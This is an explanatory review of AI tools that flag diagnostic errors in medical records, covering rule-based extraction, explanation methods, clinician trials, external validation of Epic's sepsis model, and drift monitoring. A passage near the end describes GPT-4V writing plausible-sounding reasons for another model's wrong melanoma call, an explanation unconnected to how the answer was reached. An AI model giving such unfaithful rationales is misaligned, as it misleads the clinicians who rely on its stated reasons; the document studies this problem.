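Researchers do not need to insert artificial errors into records if someone has already corrected real ones. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,480 radiology reports whose modification records preserved mistakes made in practice. Emergency notes rarely contain such corrections, because a missed diagnosis usually shows up in a later record by a different physician.

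### Leaving the decision to fixed rules

Another way to control over-flagging is to have the model only extract facts and let fixed rules decide whether there was an error. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SAFE-AI that works this way. The researchers tested it on ambulance records of 300 children in cardiac arrest, looking for errors with the drug epinephrine. The model, GPT 5.4 mini, extracts the child's weight, each dose and the times, and code that experts have checked does the arithmetic. The recommended dose is 0.01 mg per kilogram, and ten times that or more counts as a severe overdose, so for a 20-kilogram child a severe overdose starts at 2 mg.

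When the model made the judgment itself using the same guidelines, it caught 90% of overdoses, and 72% of its flags were correct. SAFE-AI caught 79%, and 85% of its flags were correct. The two performed almost equally on delayed doses. The model alone tended to misread incomplete timestamps or double-count doses mentioned in two places in the record. The abstract gives accuracies of 97.9% for overdoses and 91.6% for delays, but the results table gives 85% and 94%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

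Whether a physician should have suspected a stroke can't be calculated with a formula, as an excessive dose can. A language model could still improve e-triggers by extracting facts from the notes for a rule to use. For example, a rule for dizzy patients could use a fact that appears only in the notes, such as trouble walking. Reviewers would then know exactly why the rule had picked out a record.

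### Tests of newer models

None of these results covers the models that companies released in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence on those models comes from a different task, checking calculations in medical physics, the field that plans radiation doses. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested twelve models on this, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of the models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors, most of which were large, and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. This kind of checking is close to solved, at least where each question has a single right answer that a computer can verify.

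Models asked to make clinical judgments still raised many false alarms in a July 2026 test. *EarlyDx* (2026) tested whether models could name a patient's diagnoses from the information available at admission, and separately scored them on six conditions in which a delay is dangerous, including heart attack and sepsis. A Claude model caught 85% of those conditions, GPT-5.5 caught 75%, and the open model Nemotron-550B caught 70%. These rates matched or exceeded the clinicians' sensitivity, but only 25 to 28% of the models' alerts were correct. The Claude model raised an alert in 46 of 200 randomly chosen encounters, while the records showed one of the six conditions in 14.

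Some of the extra alerts may have been reasonable. A physician who suspects a heart attack and rules it out has acted correctly, but the final record will not list a heart attack, so a model that flags the same possibility is counted as raising a false alarm. The researchers also trained a model on recorded diagnoses, which gave the highest PPV but lowered sensitivity. They point out that such training rewards a model for not flagging diseases that nobody has confirmed. A hospital that trains a language model on its own codes to reduce false alarms therefore risks reintroducing the selective labels problem.

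## Explaining a flag to the clinician who receives it

A reviewer who opens a flagged record needs to know which visit to judge, which finding the physicians may have overlooked and which diagnosis turned up later. Unlike a score of 0.31, a summary such as "Dizziness on 3 March, trouble walking in the nursing note, no scan, stroke on 6 March" gives the reviewer all of this information, and they can check each item in a minute or two.

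A physician who gets a warning before discharge needs a different explanation, because there is no later diagnosis yet. The warning should name the dangerous disease that is still possible, the evidence for it, and the test or examination that would confirm it or rule it out. A warning such as "High risk of admission within 14 days" leaves the physician to guess whether to order a scan, admit the patient, or have a nurse phone the next day.

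Developers can try to explain a flag by building a model simple enough to read, by calculating afterwards which features raised the score, or by having a language model write out the reasons.

### Reading the Californian rules as a clinician

Hong and colleagues say one advantage of their admission model is that people can inspect it, and they suggest that physicians could apply its association rules directly. The table shows the top five rules from each of the two rule classifiers, with category names in place of numbers.

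| Diagnoses in the rule | Records | Later admitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Main diagnoses over 30 days** | | |
| Diabetes with complications, stomach disorder, nausea and vomiting, abdominal pain | 86 | 72% |
| Diabetes with complications, stomach disorder, nausea and vomiting | 142 | 67% |
| Complicated high blood pressure, nonspecific chest pain, other lower respiratory disease | 62 | 59% |
| Diabetes with complications, stomach disorder, abdominal pain | 253 | 58% |
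| Chronic obstructive lung disease, acute kidney failure | 52 | 58% |
| **All diagnoses at the current visit** | | |
| Septicemia, complication of a device or implant | 63 | 54% |
| Gangrene, other connective tissue disease | 95 | 42% |
| Gangrene, diabetes without complications | 102 | 42% |
| Pneumonia, injuries from external causes, fever of unknown origin | 65 | 41% |
| Gangrene, hardened arteries in the limbs or abdomen | 79 | 41% |

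Each visit has only one main diagnosis, so a patient who matches the first rule has made at least four visits in about a month. The combination fits gastroparesis, in which nerve damage from diabetes slows stomach emptying and causes repeated vomiting and pain. The physicians had already recorded the diabetes and a stomach disorder. They may have treated this patient badly, but nothing in the rule suggests that they missed a diagnosis.

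The gangrene rules also start from an existing diagnosis. A physician might reasonably ask why a patient with gangrene went home, but that is a question about treatment, and some of these patients may have had an amputation planned for a few days later. Emergency departments very rarely send home someone they know has septicemia, an infection of the blood, so the septicemia rule probably describes patients transferred to another hospital.

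A missed diagnosis is most plausible in patients flagged by the chest pain rule. Its respiratory category includes shortness of breath, and a patient with complicated high blood pressure who keeps returning with breathlessness and chest pain may have unrecognized heart failure. But the rule doesn't name heart failure, and a reviewer would have to work out which of at least three visits to examine.

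These rules also explain very few of the model's flags. Together they cover at most 827 of the 4.4 million training visits, about one in 5,300. The final score combines the rules with two other classifiers that use all 3,831 features, so even a patient who matches a rule may have been flagged for another reason.

### A coding fault that inspection exposed

Inspecting a model's weights can also expose errors in the data. Hong and colleagues found large weights in their logistic regression for sickle cell anemia, cystic fibrosis, some cancers, certain falls and inhaled objects. A code for fetal monitoring also made admission almost certain in the model, although they had tried to remove pregnant women from the data. The exclusion rule had missed some of them because 28% of the emergency visits with a fetal monitoring code had no pregnancy code.

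Many of these women were probably in late pregnancy and went into hospital soon afterwards to give birth. The study's definition counted each of those births as a diagnostic error. The AUC could not have revealed this fault, because the test data contained the same kind of visits and predicting them raised the score.

### What a feature attribution means

Most models are harder to interpret than a logistic regression, so developers often calculate how much each feature contributed to a particular score. The usual method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). As *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* explains, SHAP evaluates the trained model with features in different orders and averages each feature's contribution.

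Suppose a model predicts the probability of admission for an 82-year-old woman with dizziness who has been to hospital three times in the past month. Its average prediction for all patients is 2%. Its prediction for her is 5% given only her age, 8% given only her visits, and 17% given both. Together the two features add 15 percentage points, but how much each one adds depends on which is considered first.

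| Order | Points from age | Points from visits |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 3 | 12 |
| Visits first | 9 | 6 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 6 | 9 |

The averages add up to 15, and this additivity is the method's main attraction. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* describes a SHAP value more simply, as the change in the prediction if a term were missing from the record. That is only roughly right, because removing the visits would lower this woman's score by 12 points and removing her age would lower it by 9, which adds up to 21 rather than 15.

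An attribution explains the score, which may have little to do with what is wrong with the patient. This woman's visits would contribute 9 points whether her dizziness came from a stroke or from a harmless ear disorder. If nobody entered her unsteady walk as a feature, it cannot appear in the explanation, however important it is. The numbers also depend on the comparison group, so her age would contribute nothing if she were compared only with other 82-year-olds.

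A different model with the same accuracy could divide its score differently among the same inputs. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) therefore warns that its SHAP rankings are specific to the model and are not firm evidence about the disease.

Attributions are easier to use when the features mean something to a clinician. Arora, Mortagy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling*, built a model that predicts sepsis from how far each measurement lies outside the normal range. They set the normal pulse at 60 to 90. If a patient's hourly readings are 80, 88, 95, 102, 110 and 110, the excesses are 0, 0, 5, 12, 20 and 20, and the distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 31. The real method also rescales the values and limits how fast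 they can change. The AUC on test data rose from 0.79 to 0.91 when the team corrected implausible values and added these distances. A physician can check "pulse far above normal for four hours" at the bedside, but not "three visits in the past month".

Clinicians also seem to want more than attributions. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) describes an earlier study of AI advice on treating sepsis, in which clinicians rated the advice more useful when it came with feature explanations and found comparisons with alternative treatments particularly persuasive. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested advice about ordering blood products before surgery on 63 surgeons and physicians, who accepted it more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or no explanation. The measure was acceptance, which is desirable only when the advice is right.

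### Readable models or tested performance

Researchers disagree about whether explanations of this kind belong in medicine. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can understand in full instead of building a black box (a model too complex to follow) and explaining it afterwards. She reasons that an explanation matching the black box for every patient would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients, and the clinician cannot tell which.

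The standard example in favor of readable models is a project from the 1990s. Rich Caruana and other researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one produced the readable rule that asthma lowered the risk. The data showed this pattern because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to treat at home would have sent home patients who needed that care. The most accurate model, a neural network, had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could check, so the researchers decided against using it on patients.

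*Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* (2026) cites Rudin's argument against after-the-fact explanations to support a model that detects thickened heart muscle, but it explains the model's predictions with SHAP, which is an after-the-fact method.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, and two colleagues took nearly the opposite position in 2021. They worried that an explanation can make a wrong prediction look well reasoned, and recommended "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, quotes others who think clinicians need good evidence that a tool is accurate and reliable, but not an account of how it reached each recommendation. Physicians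 already prescribe some drugs based on trial results without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

But validation would probably not have caught either the asthma rule or the fetal monitoring code. Both patterns were real, and other hospitals also send asthmatic patients to intensive care and women in labor to a ward. Testing measures how well a model predicts its label, and in both cases the problem was what the label meant. Developers therefore have good reason to inspect a model even when it tests well. In California, using a model that is easier to inspect would have sacrificed almost no performance, since logistic regression alone did nearly as well as the full combination, although nobody can take in 3,831 weights at once.

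It is a separate question whether an explanation helps a clinician judge a single flag, and researchers can test that directly.

### Experiments with clinicians

The best-known experiment is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a sound model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

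| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the map could have seen that the prediction was based on bones and disregarded the prediction, but few seem to have done so. The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, though the true effect could range from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain.

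*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying models over explaining them, cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with heat maps. But accuracy fell further without them, so the experiment is evidence that the heat maps helped little, not that they did harm.

Explanations also had small effects in other studies of images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The last gain could be due to chance. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also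 saw similar images from the training data. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and some participants got worse. Neither the clinicians' age nor their experience predicted who would benefit.

Written explanations did better in one trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. This is the strongest evidence in favor of explanations, but the step-by-step version was also right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the short one. Much of the 7.2-point gap could therefore come from better advice, and the gap was no longer significant after the researchers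 adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, kept the prediction the same and changed only the explanation. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from a harmless mole and 153 primary care physicians to name a range of skin diseases. Wrong predictions lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 points when shown alone and by 21.1 when shown with reasons written by a language model. Correct predictions raised it by 8.6 points alone and by 13.4 with the written reasons.

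The physicians did better. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with written reasons, a difference that may be due to chance. With written reasons, though, their confidence better matched whether they were right. Hospitals should probably worry more about persuasive text if administrative staff, rather than physicians, screen the flags first.

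Evidence from real sources can mislead physicians as well. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and passages from textbooks and guidelines. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

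The physicians also rated whether each passage supported the model's answer. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no passage seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. Relying on the citations was reasonable, because the model was right 93% of the time when its citations seemed to support it and 66% when they didn't. The numbers are small, and the supporting passages weren't assigned at random, so the questions with convincing passages may have been harder. The finding still matters for flags that quote the patient's notes, because an accurate quotation such as "patient unsteady on standing" may not show that anyone missed a stroke.

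Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, found that 88% of 33 physicians thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses across the explanation types tested. This fits the conclusion of *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

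### Explanations and the reviewer's verdict

When a tool searches past records for errors, a persuasive explanation can also bias the reviewers' labels. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) showed three experienced doctors a language model's explanations of how patients' complaints fitted a given diagnosis. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often after reading the explanations, although 5 to 30% of the model's output contained potential errors. If reviewers of flagged records react the same way, they will confirm more flags, and the hospital will overestimate the tool's PPV. A classifier then trained on their labels will learn to reproduce the language model's output.

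Reviewers may judge a flagged record better if they assess it before reading the reasons for the flag. Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A reviewer already knows that the record was flagged, but the software can hold back the reasons until the reviewer has entered a first score on the Safer Dx form.

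### Summaries written by a language model

The most direct evidence on explaining flags comes from the October 2025 Massachusetts preprint *Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis using sequential eTriggers*, in which people involved in quality improvement rated case summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4. On average, they rated the summaries 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness in giving feedback to an individual clinician and 1.4 for usefulness in changing how the department works.

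The low second rating is not surprising. A summary of one visit can show that nobody watched a dizzy patient walk, but not that this happens mostly on night shifts or that the department has no quick way to get an MRI scan. Those causes only become visible across many cases and often appear nowhere in the notes. A hospital would have to group the confirmed errors by disease, shift and missing step to learn much about its systems.

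The high rating for individual feedback should also be read with caution, because it measures how useful the summaries seemed, not whether they were right. Among patients who returned within 72 hours, four in five of the model's flags were wrong. A fluent summary of an error that never happened would be unpleasant for the clinician who received it, and could make them more likely to dismiss the next one. A reviewer should confirm the error before the summary is sent to the clinician.

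### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation can be plausible and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In the dermatology trial, one model classified the image, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for whatever the first model had predicted. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which many heat-map methods also gave explanations that did not depend on the underlying model.

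When the same language model makes the judgment and writes the reasons, the two are more closely connected, but their order matters. If the model answers yes or no before explaining, the text of the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. Asking for the reasons first makes that influence possible but does not guarantee it.

To test whether a cited finding was the reason for a flag, a hospital can change the record. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability of a missed stroke and cites the patient's trouble walking. The hospital deletes that finding everywhere in the notes and reruns the model several times, because its answers vary. If the probability stays at 80%, the finding was probably not the reason. The hospital then restores the finding and deletes the later stroke diagnosis. If the probability now drops to 10%, the flag depended mostly on knowing how the case ended, the same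 hindsight that affects human reviewers. No such test of flags for diagnostic errors appears to have been published.

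## Checking the model in other hospitals, over time and across patient groups

A classifier that does well on test records from the hospital where it was trained may do much worse on next year's patients or at a nearby hospital. A hospital can check for this before anyone acts on a flag, and should start with the easiest check.

| Check, in order | What it can reveal | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
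| Run the unchanged model on a later period at the same hospital | Memorized patients, leaked information, drift | It finds no more errors than the trigger alone, at the number of flags reviewers can read |
| Run it unchanged on another hospital's records | Reliance on local habits, such as which tests physicians order | The same, even after the second hospital sets its own threshold |
| Run it on live data but hide the flags (silent running) | Late or missing data, the true number of flags, flags that arrive after the physician has acted | Reviewers can't keep up, or most correct flags come too late to help |

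If the model fails at the second hospital, that hospital can retrain it on its own records. It then has to test the retrained model on records from a later period.

### A readmission model at 48 hospitals

In *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested three models from one children's hospital at other hospitals and over time. Each model uses four to seven facts, such as length of stay and earlier admissions, to predict whether a child will be readmitted to the same hospital within 30 days. The table gives their AUCs.

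| Patients | Original hospital, 2016–2018 | Original hospital, 2019 | 47 other hospitals, 2019: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stay in the past six months | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) |
| At least one such stay | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) |
| Infants under six months | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 (0.53–0.74) |

Nearly all of the loss occurred at the original hospital, before the models were tested elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this was because different viruses were circulating in 2019. Another explanation may be that they measured the first column on the same records they had used to fit the models, which included a separate term for each patient. That term can account for a particular child's repeat visits, but it doesn't help with children who weren't in those records.

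Calibration was poor at most hospitals. The model for children with a recent stay was the best at ranking patients by risk, but its predicted risks matched the observed ones at only 3 of the 47 hospitals. The other two models' predictions matched at 9 hospitals each. The test was strict, because it can detect small mismatches in hospitals with 16,000 discharges a year, but at some hospitals the predicted risks were too low across the whole range.

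The 72-hour admission model in *Aspiring to clinical significance* is closer to the task here. At a third department, its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.75, its sensitivity fell from 100% to 37%, and its specificity rose from 56% to 93%. By a rough calculation, it flagged 7% of patients there, compared with 45% in the original test, a much larger change than the fall in AUC suggests. Its features included orders for blood cultures and for patient navigators (staff who help patients arrange care), and both depend on how a department works. Patients at the third department were also ten years younger on average, and 59% spoke English, compared with 87% where the team built the model. A threshold chosen in one department can therefore be close to useless in another, and resetting it requires reviewed records from the new department.

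*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled five outside studies of Epic's commercial readmission model and found an AUC of 0.70, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.73. Individual studies' AUCs ranged from 0.51 in patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home to 0.76 at a hospital in North Carolina.

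### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse. The model, released in 2018, scores hospital patients every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The counts below are for an alert at a score of 6 or more, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

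| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it found, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics. The model raised about 38 alerts for each patient whom clinicians might otherwise have treated late.

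The two AUCs differ largely because the researchers and the company defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so it could score well by flagging patients whose physicians already suspected sepsis.

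Epic disputed the result. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to the company, the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, hospitals need to tune the model first, and in live use it would probably have caught the 183 patients. The last point is fair. The threshold argument is weaker, because the model missed 67% of cases and would have missed more at a higher threshold, and its AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

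Results elsewhere were also poor. Patel and colleagues reported a pooled AUC of 0.65, and AUCs at nine hospitals in a single network ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the study came out, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company switched to the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals also train the new version on their own patients' data.

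Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
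| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old model, which ran silently alongside the new one, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same hospitals, so the revision was an improvement, but the right threshold still varied almost threefold. The last row also matters because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out everyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is about 42% of all sepsis cases.

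### Silent running

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version before clinicians used it. Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine hospitals, trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient, but clinicians could not see the scores, so the scores could not affect anyone's care or diagnosis.

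The team analyzed 198,494 encounters. At one cutoff, the model caught 82% of the sepsis cases, and 11% of its flags were correct. Changing only the definition of sepsis changed the AUC, which was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under Medicare's definition and 0.85 under the CDC's. The AUC also depended on which patients were in the sample. Emergency departments sent the patient home in 68% of the encounters, and most of these patients were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

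The same problem can arise when testing a model that flags missed diagnoses. A silent trial should report results for the patients the hospital intends to flag, and physicians should review both flagged and unflagged records without knowing which is which. Marks and colleagues found that their language models ranked in a similar order in the academic center and the rest of the network, but they still recommend a silent trial before use.

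### How a working model gets worse

A model that passes all these checks can still deteriorate later, a problem researchers call drift. A clear US example dates from October 1, 2015, when hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10).

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, measured the effect with records from a Boston hospital. They could not get Epic's original sepsis model, so they trained their own with similar inputs on records from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on later years.

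| AUC | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without them | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression with diagnosis codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without them | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The network relied on codes that stopped appearing in the records, and by the last period it was barely better than chance. When the team mixed all the years together in training and testing, the codes barely improved the AUC, which was 0.787 with them and 0.783 without, so a random split would not have revealed the danger.

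Logistic regression lost about the same amount of performance with or without codes, so something else was changing as well. The hospital had begun taking fewer cultures early in the stay. Because a culture order is part of the definition of sepsis, the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12, which means the label had changed along with the inputs.

Hong and colleagues trained their admission model on Californian records from 2009, so it learned from ICD-9 codes. A hospital using the model today would have to sort ICD-10 codes into the same broad categories. Using broad categories reduces the effect of the change, but every mismatch would alter a feature. Triggers that compare the diagnosis codes of two visits would also have been less reliable in late 2015, when many patients had an old code for the first visit and a new one for the return. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine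 Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) suggests that labels taken from discharge codes are generally more affected by such changes than labels based on laboratory values.

A new record system can have a similar effect. When Marks and colleagues assembled their 288 records, the academic center could supply only cases from 2024 onward because it joined the network's Epic system that year. Codes for intensive care also became more reliable in 2024, so the team ignored earlier transfers to intensive care. A hospital that used the same trigger before and after these changes would have seen the trigger's yield change for reasons unrelated to diagnosis.

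Admission practice matters most when a model's label is a later admission. The US Veterans Health Administration has a risk score that ranks more than five million patients by their chance of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the PPV for the top tenth of patients fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores, adding about 18,000 false positives. Most of the fall came with the 2019 scores, whose outcomes ran up to March 2020, so the pandemic can explain only part of it. Over the same period, the share of patients who were hospitalized or died dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%.

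That drop explains most of the decline in PPV. By the odds calculation used earlier for rare errors, PPV would have fallen from 18.2% to about 14.9% even if sensitivity and specificity had not changed. The score ranked patients only slightly worse than before, but it always marks a tenth of them as high-risk, however many are really in danger. An emergency department that admits fewer patients because its wards are full would see the same pattern, even if its physicians missed diagnoses just as often as before.

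Averages can also hide drift. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) tested 1,010 prediction tasks for shifts over time, using data from 2015 to 2020. Only 9.7% showed a shift in the whole population, but 93.0% showed one in some group of patients.

### What to check every month

Regulators in the United States and Europe ask for monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026). The limits below assume the hypothetical classifier from the section on rare errors, which flags about 41 triggered records a month. About 34% of those flags are correct.

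| What to count | Example limit | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each input, compared with its level at launch | Standardized difference above 0.1 | New codes, forms or laboratory methods |
| Missing values for each input | Twice the rate at launch | A broken data connection |
| Flags | Fewer than 22 or more than 60 | Changed inputs or patients |
| Share of flags that reviewers confirm, over three months | Below 25% | Rarer errors or worse ranking |
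| Share of error-free records flagged in each patient group, over a year | A gap of more than 10 points | Drift in one group |

The standardized difference is the change in an input's average divided by its standard deviation. Kolla and colleagues used a limit of 0.1, and 19 of the inputs to the veterans' score crossed it. Removing those inputs and retraining did not reduce the drift, so crossing the limit is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause. The limits for the monthly number of flags are its usual value plus or minus three times the square root of that value. Chance alone seldom moves the number outside this range.

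*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (2026) proposes an alarm when the population stability index exceeds 0.25. The index compares the share of records in each score band with the share at launch:

index = sum over all bands of (share now − share at launch) × ln(share now / share at launch)

Suppose 80% of records had low scores at launch, 15% medium and 5% high, and the shares are now 70%, 20% and 10%. The population stability index is only 0.06, although the share of high scores has doubled. A hospital that watched only this index would not notice the increase until its reviewers were overworked.

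Small, steady changes are easier to see on a cumulative sum chart, the method used in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), a study of AI for chest X-rays. If flags rise from 41 to 50 a month and stay there, no single month exceeds the limit of 60. A chart that adds up each month's excess over 44 would grow by 6 a month, reaching 30 in the fifth month and passing an alarm set at 26.

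*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends setting one limit for issuing a warning and another for switching the system off, and finding the cause of a problem before retraining. After a change of record system, the safest course is to repeat the silent run, with the flags hidden again.

### When a flag changes the outcome

Monitoring becomes harder once clinicians act on flags. Suppose a group of departments flags 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,100 would be admitted within 14 days without intervention. If nurses phone every flagged patient the next day and the calls prevent three in ten of those admissions, 770 patients are admitted. The calls therefore lower the PPV from 11% to 7.7%, even though the model has not changed.

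If the developer retrains on these records, the model learns that such patients are at lower risk and gives them lower scores. Staff then stop calling them, and the admissions that the calls had prevented return. The pneumonia model treated asthma as protective for the same reason. When a flag leads the physician to admit the patient immediately, the case disappears from the training data, since a model of admission after discharge trains only on people who went home.

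*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (2021) describes how T-MACS, a model that emergency physicians use for chest pain, performs worse as a result of being used. Its use changes both the mix of patients and the link between their symptoms and outcomes. Machine-learning researchers call predictions that have such effects performative.

Flags can also make a model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert may prompt a physician to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can help create the label used to judge it. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model went live, which is reassuring, but every site had already been using alerts from the old model.

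The cleanest solution is a held-out group. The software randomly picks, say, one flagged patient in ten and stores the flag without showing it. Those patients get ordinary care, so their outcomes show how accurate the model still is and give the developer undistorted labels for retraining. Comparing them with the other flagged patients also shows whether acting on flags helps.

Holding out flagged patients puts them at risk. In the example, 1,000 people would get no call, and about 33 of them would have an avoidable admission. In return, the hospitals would know the true PPV to within about two percentage points. A single department with 1,000 flags a year would hold out 100 patients and see about 11 admissions, which is compatible with a PPV anywhere from 6 to 19%. That department would withhold help and learn very little, so small departments need to pool their data. A held-out group is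 easiest to justify when nobody yet knows whether acting on a flag helps, and hard to defend when the flag is for a specific danger such as a possible stroke.

The feedback is weaker when the model searches past records, because the patients' outcomes are already fixed. It returns if developers retrain the model only on flagged records that physicians have read, which is another reason to keep sampling unflagged records.

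### Errors that never reach the record

An emergency department usually learns of a missed diagnosis because the patient comes back. *Aspiring to clinical significance* acknowledges that it probably missed patients admitted outside the study's own hospital system, and the models that Carroll and colleagues tested count only returns to the same hospital. People who use several hospitals, or who stay away because of cost, distance or a bad first experience, will therefore seem to have had fewer diagnostic errors than they really had.

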